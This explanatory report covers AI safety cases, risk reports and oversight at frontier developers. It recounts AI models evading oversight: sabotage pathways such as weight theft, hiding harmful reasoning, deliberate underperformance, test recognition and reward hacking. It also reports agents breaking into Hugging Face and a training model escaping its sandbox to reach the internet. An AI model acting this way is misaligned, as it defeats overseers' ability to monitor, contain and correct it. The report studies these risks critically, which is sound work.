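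*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by the company's researcher Sam Bowman (2025), describes a different argument that the company had planned to make. It had three largely independent parts: the model is too weak to commit sabotage, it has no tendency to try, and the company would catch it if it did. None was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that the model had no hidden hostile aims, but could not rule out that something unusual in a conversation would make it act out of character. The monitoring was also incomplete.

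The team instead described nine pathways to catastrophe, such as the model tampering with safety research, stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), or sabotaging decisions inside a government. It then assembled a few dozen small claims and wrote a couple of pages on each pathway, explaining which claims made that pathway unlikely. Three general claims supported most of the argument.

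- Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It made basic errors in arithmetic, invented functions that did not exist in common software, and tried to receive payments into made-up accounts.
- It could not reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks. In one test, researchers gave it an ordinary task along with a harmful one that it had to carry out unnoticed. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task.
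- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next, although it might still misbehave in rare, isolated cases.

For each claim, Anthropic asked whether the model could have deceived the testers. On the first claim, it argued that it had trained Opus 4 hard to perform well, which makes deliberate underperformance difficult. It also argued that appearing unreliable would have led Anthropic to use the model less, which would not help a model with secret plans. Lastly, Opus 4 fitted a gradual trend of improvement. For that trend to be false, models would have had to jump from being truly unreliable to being reliable enough to fake unreliability.

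The defeaters for the second claim are harder to rule out. Anthropic was not confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability to deceive. Part of the training had probably also discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, so the reasoning may not show everything that influenced the model's actions. METR reviewed the report and found the evidence reasonably complete, but thought this claim was too vague about which tasks it covered and did not hold for simple reasoning.

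Anthropic also said the case applied to Opus 4.1 but not to two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which had shown signs of recognising when they were being tested. Of the nine pathways, the company was least able to rule out the model leaking confidential information to harm its developer, though it considered this pathway the furthest from a direct catastrophe.

The report came out five months after the model, so it could not have informed the release decision. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a case for a model this capable, and the company wrote this one as practice.

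### The later reports

Anthropic published its first general Risk Report in February 2026, under a new version of its policy, and expected to publish one every three to six months. The reports cover a small number of catastrophic risks and go beyond the analysis in the system cards.

The argument has changed as the models have improved. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the first claim is about what people would expect from experience with earlier models, the second is about the results of the alignment assessment (tests of how the model behaves), and the third is that the model is unable to undermine that assessment. Weakness at complex tasks, which came first in the 2025 report, is now one of the points supporting the third claim.

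In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its Mythos Preview model as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but wrote that the same standard of work would be insufficient for more capable models.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims. One is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that nothing important is missing from it. Two others show where the argument is weakest. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned across all its work without anyone having noticed, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one were. The case therefore depends heavily on undetected misalignment being unlikely,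 and a sceptical reader should spend most time on that claim.

The overall rating rose from "very low" to "low", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents. The increase is some evidence that the ratings are not meant only to reassure. Neither rating corresponds to a published probability, and in 2025 Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise figure.

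### How sure anyone can be

A safety case can be weak even when each of its sub-claims looks strong. With the added claim about code changes, the case for the coding agent has five sub-claims, and all of them have to be true. If the author is 95 per cent sure of each and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95 to the power of five, or about 77 per cent. With ten sub-claims, it falls to about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of a case with ten independent sub-claims, the author would have to be about 99.5 per cent sure of each.

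Sub-claims are seldom independent, so confidence in the whole case can be higher or lower than it would be if they were. Suppose a case needs five sub-claims to be true, and each is 95 per cent certain. If one mistake would make all five false, and nothing else would make any of them false, confidence in the whole case is also 95 per cent. If only one can fail at a time, the five chances of failure add up and confidence falls to 75 per cent. For ten sub-claims, the range is 50 to 95 per cent.

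Shared causes of error do more damage when a safety case relies on backup arguments. Suppose a developer has three arguments for safety, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. But if there is a 5 per cent chance of a single underlying mistake that would defeat all three, the chance that they all fail is at least 5 per cent, or fifty times as high.

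A model that recognises tests is a shared cause of this kind. Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company accepts this would weaken the evidence from behavioural tests. It also accepts that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers think, which would reduce confidence in that monitoring. A developer who counted good behaviour in tests and good monitoring as independent layers of protection would then be overconfident.

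The chance that a safety argument is flawed can also add more risk than the argument estimates. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets a target risk below one in ten million a year. Suppose the author shows convincingly that a system meets this target, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the reasoning contains a serious flaw, in which case the true risk is one in a thousand a year. That possibility alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the target. More testing within the same argument will hardly change this figure, but a second argument that could not fail for the same reason would help more.

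*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident to be in a safety case. The percentages in these examples are useful mainly for finding the weakest claim, since authors usually choose a figure such as "95 per cent" by judgement. Anthropic's words, such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", avoid false precision, but readers cannot multiply them and may understand them differently.

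A safety argument can leave out an important claim, and high confidence in the claims it does include won't fix that. In 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that deals with AI systems doing AI research. It found that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

### How cases go wrong

The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is still the standard cautionary example. Feakins and colleagues cite Haddon-Cave's 2009 review for the idea of "paper safety", which they describe as a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what people already believe.

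People who already believe a safety case's conclusion look for evidence that supports it, and the format makes this easy because each box in the diagram needs only something that fits. The obvious remedy is to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, but a busy company can easily cut that search short. Anthropic had deliberately trained models to misbehave so that it could test its alignment arguments, but in October 2026 it acknowledged that it had done less of this testing than it had intended.

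Cases also fail when a large amount of evidence hides the lack of an argument. A reader who sees forty test results may assume that together they establish something. This fault is minor in the template for cyberattacks, but it would be more serious in many system cards if people treated them as safety cases.

A safety case has no effect unless people use it. Tim Kelly, whose 1999 doctoral thesis set out GSN, complained in 2008 of safety cases that had become "shelf-ware". Feakins and colleagues criticise a paper by Bowen and others for suggesting that "testing can stop" once a developer has one compelling case. By contrast, engineers keep checking military equipment until it leaves service.

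The work on Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report took about six months and was useful in itself. The team spent most of the later months asking people what would happen if the model did something strange: who would see it, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. Bowman recalls that this uncovered a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, even though it mattered for two or three of the pathways. The team had previously written detailed cases for hypothetical models, and he found that working with a real one changed the team's priorities considerably.

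### Whether safety cases discourage honest inquiry

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that asking researchers for a safety case encourages them to start from the conclusion that the model is safe and look for reasons to support it. He thinks the pressure is worse because a company that couldn't make a good case would very likely carry on anyway, and would want the document to make the company look as good as possible.

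He would prefer a risk report that collects all the important evidence for and against danger. It would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees about their worries, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. The report would not have to state how large the risk is, since experts disagree so much about that.

The best argument against Greenblatt's proposal, which he also considers, is that developers should bear the burden of proof. Evidence about advanced AI will probably be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. This lack of evidence can sound like permission to continue if the public expects a risk report, but if the public expects a safety case, it sounds like a reason to stop, because the company cannot show that its model is safe.

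He agrees that the burden should lie with developers, but doubts that demanding safety cases would place it there. He expects companies to write bad ones, and doesn't think a poorly argued document would alarm people enough to make a company stop.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described paper safety, a fault that safety engineers have argued about for years. In their view, a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development, so developers don't have to choose between arguing and gathering evidence. They think his criticism does apply to the AI safety cases developers now write.

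The reply is right about what a safety case should be, but Greenblatt's objection is about what companies will write under pressure. The Nimrod's safety case was flawed even though the industry that produced it had decades of experience and a sound definition of a safety case. However, a company that wants to look good can also leave things out of a risk report, as Greenblatt admits.

Changing the name may not help much. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered Haddon-Cave's "risk cases" and rejected them. Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reviewers read a separate risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases. They are right about the history, but that doesn't rule out using both documents, much as a court hears both a prosecution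 and a defence.

Anthropic's reports already combine elements of a risk report and a safety case. Bowman says the company chose the term "risk report" because "safety case" implies a rigour that AI safety has not reached. Yet, like a safety case, the 2025 report has a top claim, sub-claims and evidence, and in its introduction Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage. Greenblatt would accept a safety case inside a risk report, as long as the report includes criticism from outsiders and the company admits when it can no longer make a convincing case.

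## Who does the work, who checks it and who signs

The honesty of a risk report or safety case depends partly on who writes it. An engineer who has spent a year building a model is badly placed to argue, three weeks before launch, that the company should hold it back. An outsider with no stake in the launch could argue that freely but might not know which records to ask for.

### How a developer divides the work

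Developers usually split the job among several groups. One team trains the model, and another measures what it can do and tries to break its safeguards. The people who write the assessment, often from the testing team, turn the results into an argument. Internal reviewers look for gaps and make a recommendation. The risk owner, usually a senior executive, then accepts the remaining risk or refuses to. The board of directors oversees the executives and can replace them.

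OpenAI's testing teams write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The company's leaders appoint the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews both reports and recommends what to do. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the leaders can reject the group's advice.

Management ordinarily makes release decisions at OpenAI, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it, under terms that Delaware's attorney general set for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. News reports that give only one of them the final say are therefore partly right. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* says that management makes the final decision, while Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) gives final authority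 over releases to the committee.

The committee, which can stop OpenAI's products, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the foundation, Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and its remit covers safety and security practices across OpenAI. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He is a researcher who has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

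A power to halt releases is useful only if the committee hears about problems in time and has people who can understand them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that the nonprofit is overseeing the company less closely than the restructuring was meant to ensure, and thinks the nonprofit may lack the staff and access it needs. The group acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

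Anthropic gives more of the decision to one named official. Its 2025 policy required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to decide together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision and the reports and feedback behind it. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, but the officer still approves internal uses of new models, according to a safety goal that Anthropic retired in October.

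Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, "appropriate" governance bodies will approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The framework names three councils as examples, two inside Google DeepMind and one at Google. An outsider cannot tell from this which council would approve a given plan, or what would happen if two disagreed.

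| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) | Google DeepMind (February 2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Testing teams, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Testing teams, in similar reports | Staff, in a response plan |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and outside experts | No separate adviser named |
| Decides | Company leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more of the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council |
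| Can overrule | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board, through its ordinary powers over executives | No body named |

Whoever can change the rules also influences later decisions. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, several department heads and the top executives can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the legal department runs the process. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for the company's duties under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI doesn't say that either body must approve them. It promises to publish each important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

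### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often organise this work into three "lines of defence". Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied this structure to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023).

- The first line is the people who create the risk and manage it day to day. In an AI company, these are the research and product teams and their managers.
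- The second line supports and challenges them. It includes specialists in risk management, law and security, who set common methods and check that the teams follow them.
- The third line is internal audit. Auditors check whether the other two lines are working and report directly to the board, so that executives cannot soften the findings.

Suppose a company's policy requires it to monitor every test of a hacking model. The engineers running a test switch the monitoring on. A risk team is supposed to check that they have done so and to assess whether the monitoring would catch the model breaking out of its test environment. Six months later, an auditor picks thirty tests at random and finds that four ran unmonitored, and that the risk team had relied on the engineers' word. The auditor reports both findings to the board.

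Schuett thinks the model could reveal risks that nobody has taken charge of, make existing safety work more effective, and give the board a source of information other than management. In a later article, he argued that developers of advanced AI need internal audit in particular, and that employees could also take concerns to the auditors.

The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security before the financial crisis. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff often lacked the status to challenge the people making money. An AI company that adopts the model could repeat this failure if its auditors are too junior to challenge its star researchers.

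AI companies depart from the model mainly in the second and third lines. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, but the executives it advises also choose its members. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan has done both first- and second-line work. The company made him its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, when he was also its chief science officer. A chief scientist understands the models and other researchers will listen to him, but he also has to judge the safety of work he is responsible for.

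The EU's Code of Practice is meant to prevent this overlap. Signatories must give at least one executive the job of supporting and monitoring risk management, and that executive may not also run research or product development. The Code also calls for someone to assure the board that the process works, which is the role of the third line.

### Close to the work or apart from it

A separate safety team can say no without letting down its own project. However, it usually hears about problems late, when the model is finished and the easy fixes are no longer possible, and it depends on others to tell it what to look at. A safety specialist embedded with the engineers hears about a risky shortcut on the day somebody suggests it, but shares the team's deadline and may depend on its manager for a promotion.

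Anthropic's sabotage report benefited from being written by people who could spend months questioning their colleagues, whereas the Nimrod safety case suffered from being written far from the aircraft's base.

Outside investigators often have too little time to do all the analysis themselves. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total after further visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

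A second checker adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first. Anthropic tried an extra check on a sample of its training data, looking for serious conflicts with the document that describes how its models should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Stopping was a sensible use of staff time if there were no more conflicts to find. But the check was designed to find conflicts that Claude, Anthropic's own model, could detect, so it would also have found nothing if the remaining conflicts were ones Claude tends to overlook.

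Checkers who work closely with a developer as its employees also risk being dismissed by it. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could make other employees more reluctant to talk to outsiders. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot make public, but employees will probably still remember the dismissals when deciding whether to raise a concern.

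### Scoring the published policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of how companies describe these arrangements. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The researchers published the passage they relied on and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can dispute a specific reading.

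Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting practices that a competitor has already promised.

That gap was widest in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75 per cent and the median score was 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because developers can copy governance from other industries, whereas parts of the risk analysis are still unsolved. Even so, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion and three other companies scored 25. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

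The researchers also found three weaknesses that nearly all the companies shared:

- Most made almost no commitment to look for risks that were not already on their lists.
- None scored above 25 per cent on saying how much risk it would tolerate.
- For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

Many policies say that the company "may consider" a drastic step such as pausing development, but leave unclear who could order or veto it. This gives managers room to respond to events that nobody foresaw, but it also means that outsiders can rarely show that a company has broken its word. A company may even have a legal reason to stay vague, because a promise to consider something is very hard to violate, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

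Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their criteria adapt the framework by Campos and colleagues, which several of the same researchers helped to write, so a company with a different but reasonable method could lose marks. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent therefore does not mean that it does a third of what safety requires. The scores also go out of date quickly, as Anthropic replaced the policy behind its score within about two months.

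The study's larger limitation is that it scored documents rather than practice. A company may do careful work without publishing it, or ignore a good published procedure when a launch is late. Anthropic's score of 75 per cent for having a risk officer does not show whether that officer has ever refused anything. To find out, someone would have to read the decisions and talk to the people who made them.

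### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Outside organisations have tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that they had supplemented its own tests of GPT-5 by examining, among other things, the model's capacity for hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Such testers learn what a model does when they question it, but much less about how the company trained it, what staff have seen, or whether the company's monitoring works.

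Embedded assessors are meant to fill that gap by working inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
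|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks on site; no public results about models used only inside the company |
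| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

The resources are an improvement on those of the Hugging Face investigation. Six people working for four months provide roughly 500 working days, whereas the three investigators in the summer had at most 18 on site between them.

The four jobs differ in how independent they are. Goodfire specialises in reading the internal workings of models, and its main task is to help OpenAI find and fix faults. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. It could make the models safer, but an engineer who helps repair a system shouldn't also certify it. Transluce has the clearest auditing role, since it will judge the tests that OpenAI's safety cases rely on. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation will examine how well those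 tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions.

### The four claims Apollo will test

Apollo's assignment is the closest to reviewing a safety case. It will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' intentions:

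1. Training gave the models no incentive to do so.
2. Demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring such behaviour out.
3. The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

The third of the four claims depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model has made three attempts and monitoring has a one in five chance of noticing each. If the chances are independent, there is a 51 per cent probability that the records show no attempts. A clean record is good evidence only if the monitoring would have caught most attempts, so readers of Apollo's reports should check the fourth claim before relying on the third. The second claim is weakened in a similar way when models recognise that they are being tested.

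Apollo has negotiated fairly strong rights to publish. It will report its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo may publish something an employee has told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not what. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

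### How much the assessors can see

Critics soon objected that these terms give assessors far less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Employees who fear the company's reaction are therefore unlikely to get in touch.

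Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessment teams, and that it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) METR had said in October that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

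OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors will see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, which is much more than outside testers usually get. A company also has legitimate reasons to withhold some things, because its messages contain customers' data, private matters about staff and details that would help someone steal a model. But thousands of its employees see many of these things every day under a duty of confidentiality, which assessors could also accept.

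The narrow access limits some inquiries more than others. Apollo can learn a lot about whether training rewarded deception by studying the training data and running experiments, but much less about whether the company follows its own rules. An assessor would more likely discover a lapse like the missing monitoring in July from an engineer's worried message than from a copy of the model. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assignments covers compliance with OpenAI's own commitments, which he regards as the main purpose of embedded evaluators. He still welcomes the agreements as a first step with credible partners, which seems right as long as the later steps follow.

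### Audit duties and shared standards

OpenAI chose its assessors, agreed terms with them and could decline to renew the agreements. The company says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord is voluntary too.

The law can make outside checks harder to avoid. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the United States, Illinois' Senate Bill 315 includes audit duties for AI developers. A legal duty means an audit must take place, but it does less to improve the audit if the company can still choose a friendly auditor and decide what that auditor sees. Financial audits have this problem too, because companies pay their own auditors, but those auditors work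 to detailed accounting rules and can lose their licences.

AI auditors have no equivalent rules. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* sets out what an assessment should disclose: which system the assessors tested, what tools it had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they used, and how they checked the results. Readers could use those details to compare two assessments, or to notice that one team had spent far less time testing the model than the other, but auditors would still have no threshold for unacceptable risk.

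Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. They know the technology better than almost anyone, and a standard that ignored how developers work would probably fail. But each company would benefit from a standard it already meets. Unless outsiders get a real vote, auditors could end up checking the companies against rules the companies wrote.

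## Reviews before training and internal use

A review just before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is training, testing or using it internally. At those stages no customer can misuse the model, so filters against malicious users do little. The danger is that the model itself does something nobody authorised, and OpenAI accepts in *Path to Astra* that this can happen during internal development as well as after release. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test.

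Release dates can still affect those early stages. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that, months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times account relies on unnamed employees and on messages the reporters saw. If it is right, executives put the launch schedule ahead of monitoring long before any release review.

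OpenAI's written rules left room for this. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards throughout development only for models at the Critical level. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released, and internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get round human oversight. A test run on a model that nobody has rated yet could easily fall outside both.

### What OpenAI wants to see before a training run

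OpenAI's guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, call for structured safety documents before the company starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Including continued runs matters because training changes the model, so an argument that was sound in the first week may not fit the model in the fourth.

The argument has three technical parts, according to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

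| Part | What the training team has to show | How it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Training does not reward cheating or other unwanted behaviour | Review the training tasks by machine and by hand, and repair those a model can win by cheating |
| Containment | The model cannot get out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it works in | Use partly trained models to attack the sandbox and the systems around it, then close the gaps |
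| Monitoring | Staff would notice known kinds of misbehaviour in time to act | Use monitors that miss very little, and set deadlines for answering serious alerts |

The Indian Express reports that the team should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which further work stops. OpenAI recommends hiding the model's written reasoning from the programs that grade its answers. If a grader penalised bad intentions in the reasoning, the model might learn to leave them out while still acting on them, and the monitors would lose some of their best evidence.

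Under the operating rules, somebody else on the team writes a dissent report, in which they look for flaws in the safety case and estimate the risk separately. The training team has to answer the report. The report resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run.

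The guidelines give each of these reviewers a veto, which is a real change from the *Preparedness Framework*, under which OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. But of the three positions named, only the head of safety works mainly on safety. OpenAI tries to correct for this by holding the leaders responsible for a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also reports.

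If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately begin a planned pause of every approved run that relies on that case. It should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output. A model that cheats may already have written another model's training data or graded that model's answers, and stopping the cheating model would not undo the effect on the other one.

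The guidelines also cover who can see the evidence. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. After a serious incident, employees can apply for the original records of what the model did. OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends. The guidelines don't require OpenAI to publish a safety case before a run, when outside criticism would be most useful.

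### How far the guidelines go

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. They exclude internal and external deployment, as well as pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Excluding pretraining is fairly easy to defend, since a model at that stage does not normally act through tools, but excluding internal deployment is harder to defend because employees may connect a model to the company's most sensitive systems.

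OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It was still implementing the recommendations when it published them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full implementation would be a vast improvement on current practice but did not know whether it would be enough.

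Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI was requiring an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI had called such cases an aspiration only six weeks earlier, so many of the approved documents probably fall well short of what a nuclear engineer would accept. Still, even a modest safety case requires somebody to name the job, describe its risks and get permission. But if staff have to write one for each of many small jobs, they may start copying the last one instead of assessing the new job's risks.

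### From research to internal use to release

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safety reviews between research, internal deployment and release. These reviews fill part of the gap. At each stage, the company asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Where OpenAI puts most weight |
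|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, staff messages on Slack, code and internal systems | The model's alignment, controls on the surrounding system, and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment and system controls, with added protection against misuse |

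The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the details of internal access, which help explain why the main safeguards change between training and internal use. A company can isolate a model completely during training, but engineers have little use for an assistant that cannot open the code repository. Once OpenAI gives the model that access, the company depends more on the model's tendency to stay within its limits and on programs that block or detect violations.

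The review before internal deployment therefore needs a different kind of evidence. A hundred failed attempts to escape from a sandbox are weak evidence of what a model will do with an engineer's passwords. The review has to rely on the model's behaviour during research, where it may have behaved well because it recognised the tests or because nothing there gave it a reason to misbehave. As a further safeguard, OpenAI monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

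It is less clear who makes these decisions than in the training guidelines. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This wording does not specify which decisions reach either body, which an engineer would need to know if they thought a model was moving into internal use too soon.

### The pause in August

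OpenAI's first large stoppage happened before it published any of these rules. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its frontier models from generating output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then considered each job separately before letting it resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with its own attacks, and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run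 that used tools.

OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It first wanted to use smaller runs and tests to study how the models behaved, check whether the safeguards worked, and look for more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

The condition for restarting an ordinary job was fairly easy to check, because the job's environment either met the new standard or didn't. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into environments that met it first. The condition for the largest run was vaguer. OpenAI listed the kinds of evidence it wanted but didn't say how much would be enough, so its announcements show that OpenAI was satisfied but not how close the decision was.

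### The halt in September

On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses. It got limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the run went on for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

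Under a rule that OpenAI had announced in August, staff have 30 minutes after the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. A model reaching the internet from a sealed environment looks like such a breach, so the published timings suggest that either OpenAI did not give the alert its highest priority or staff took about two hours too long.

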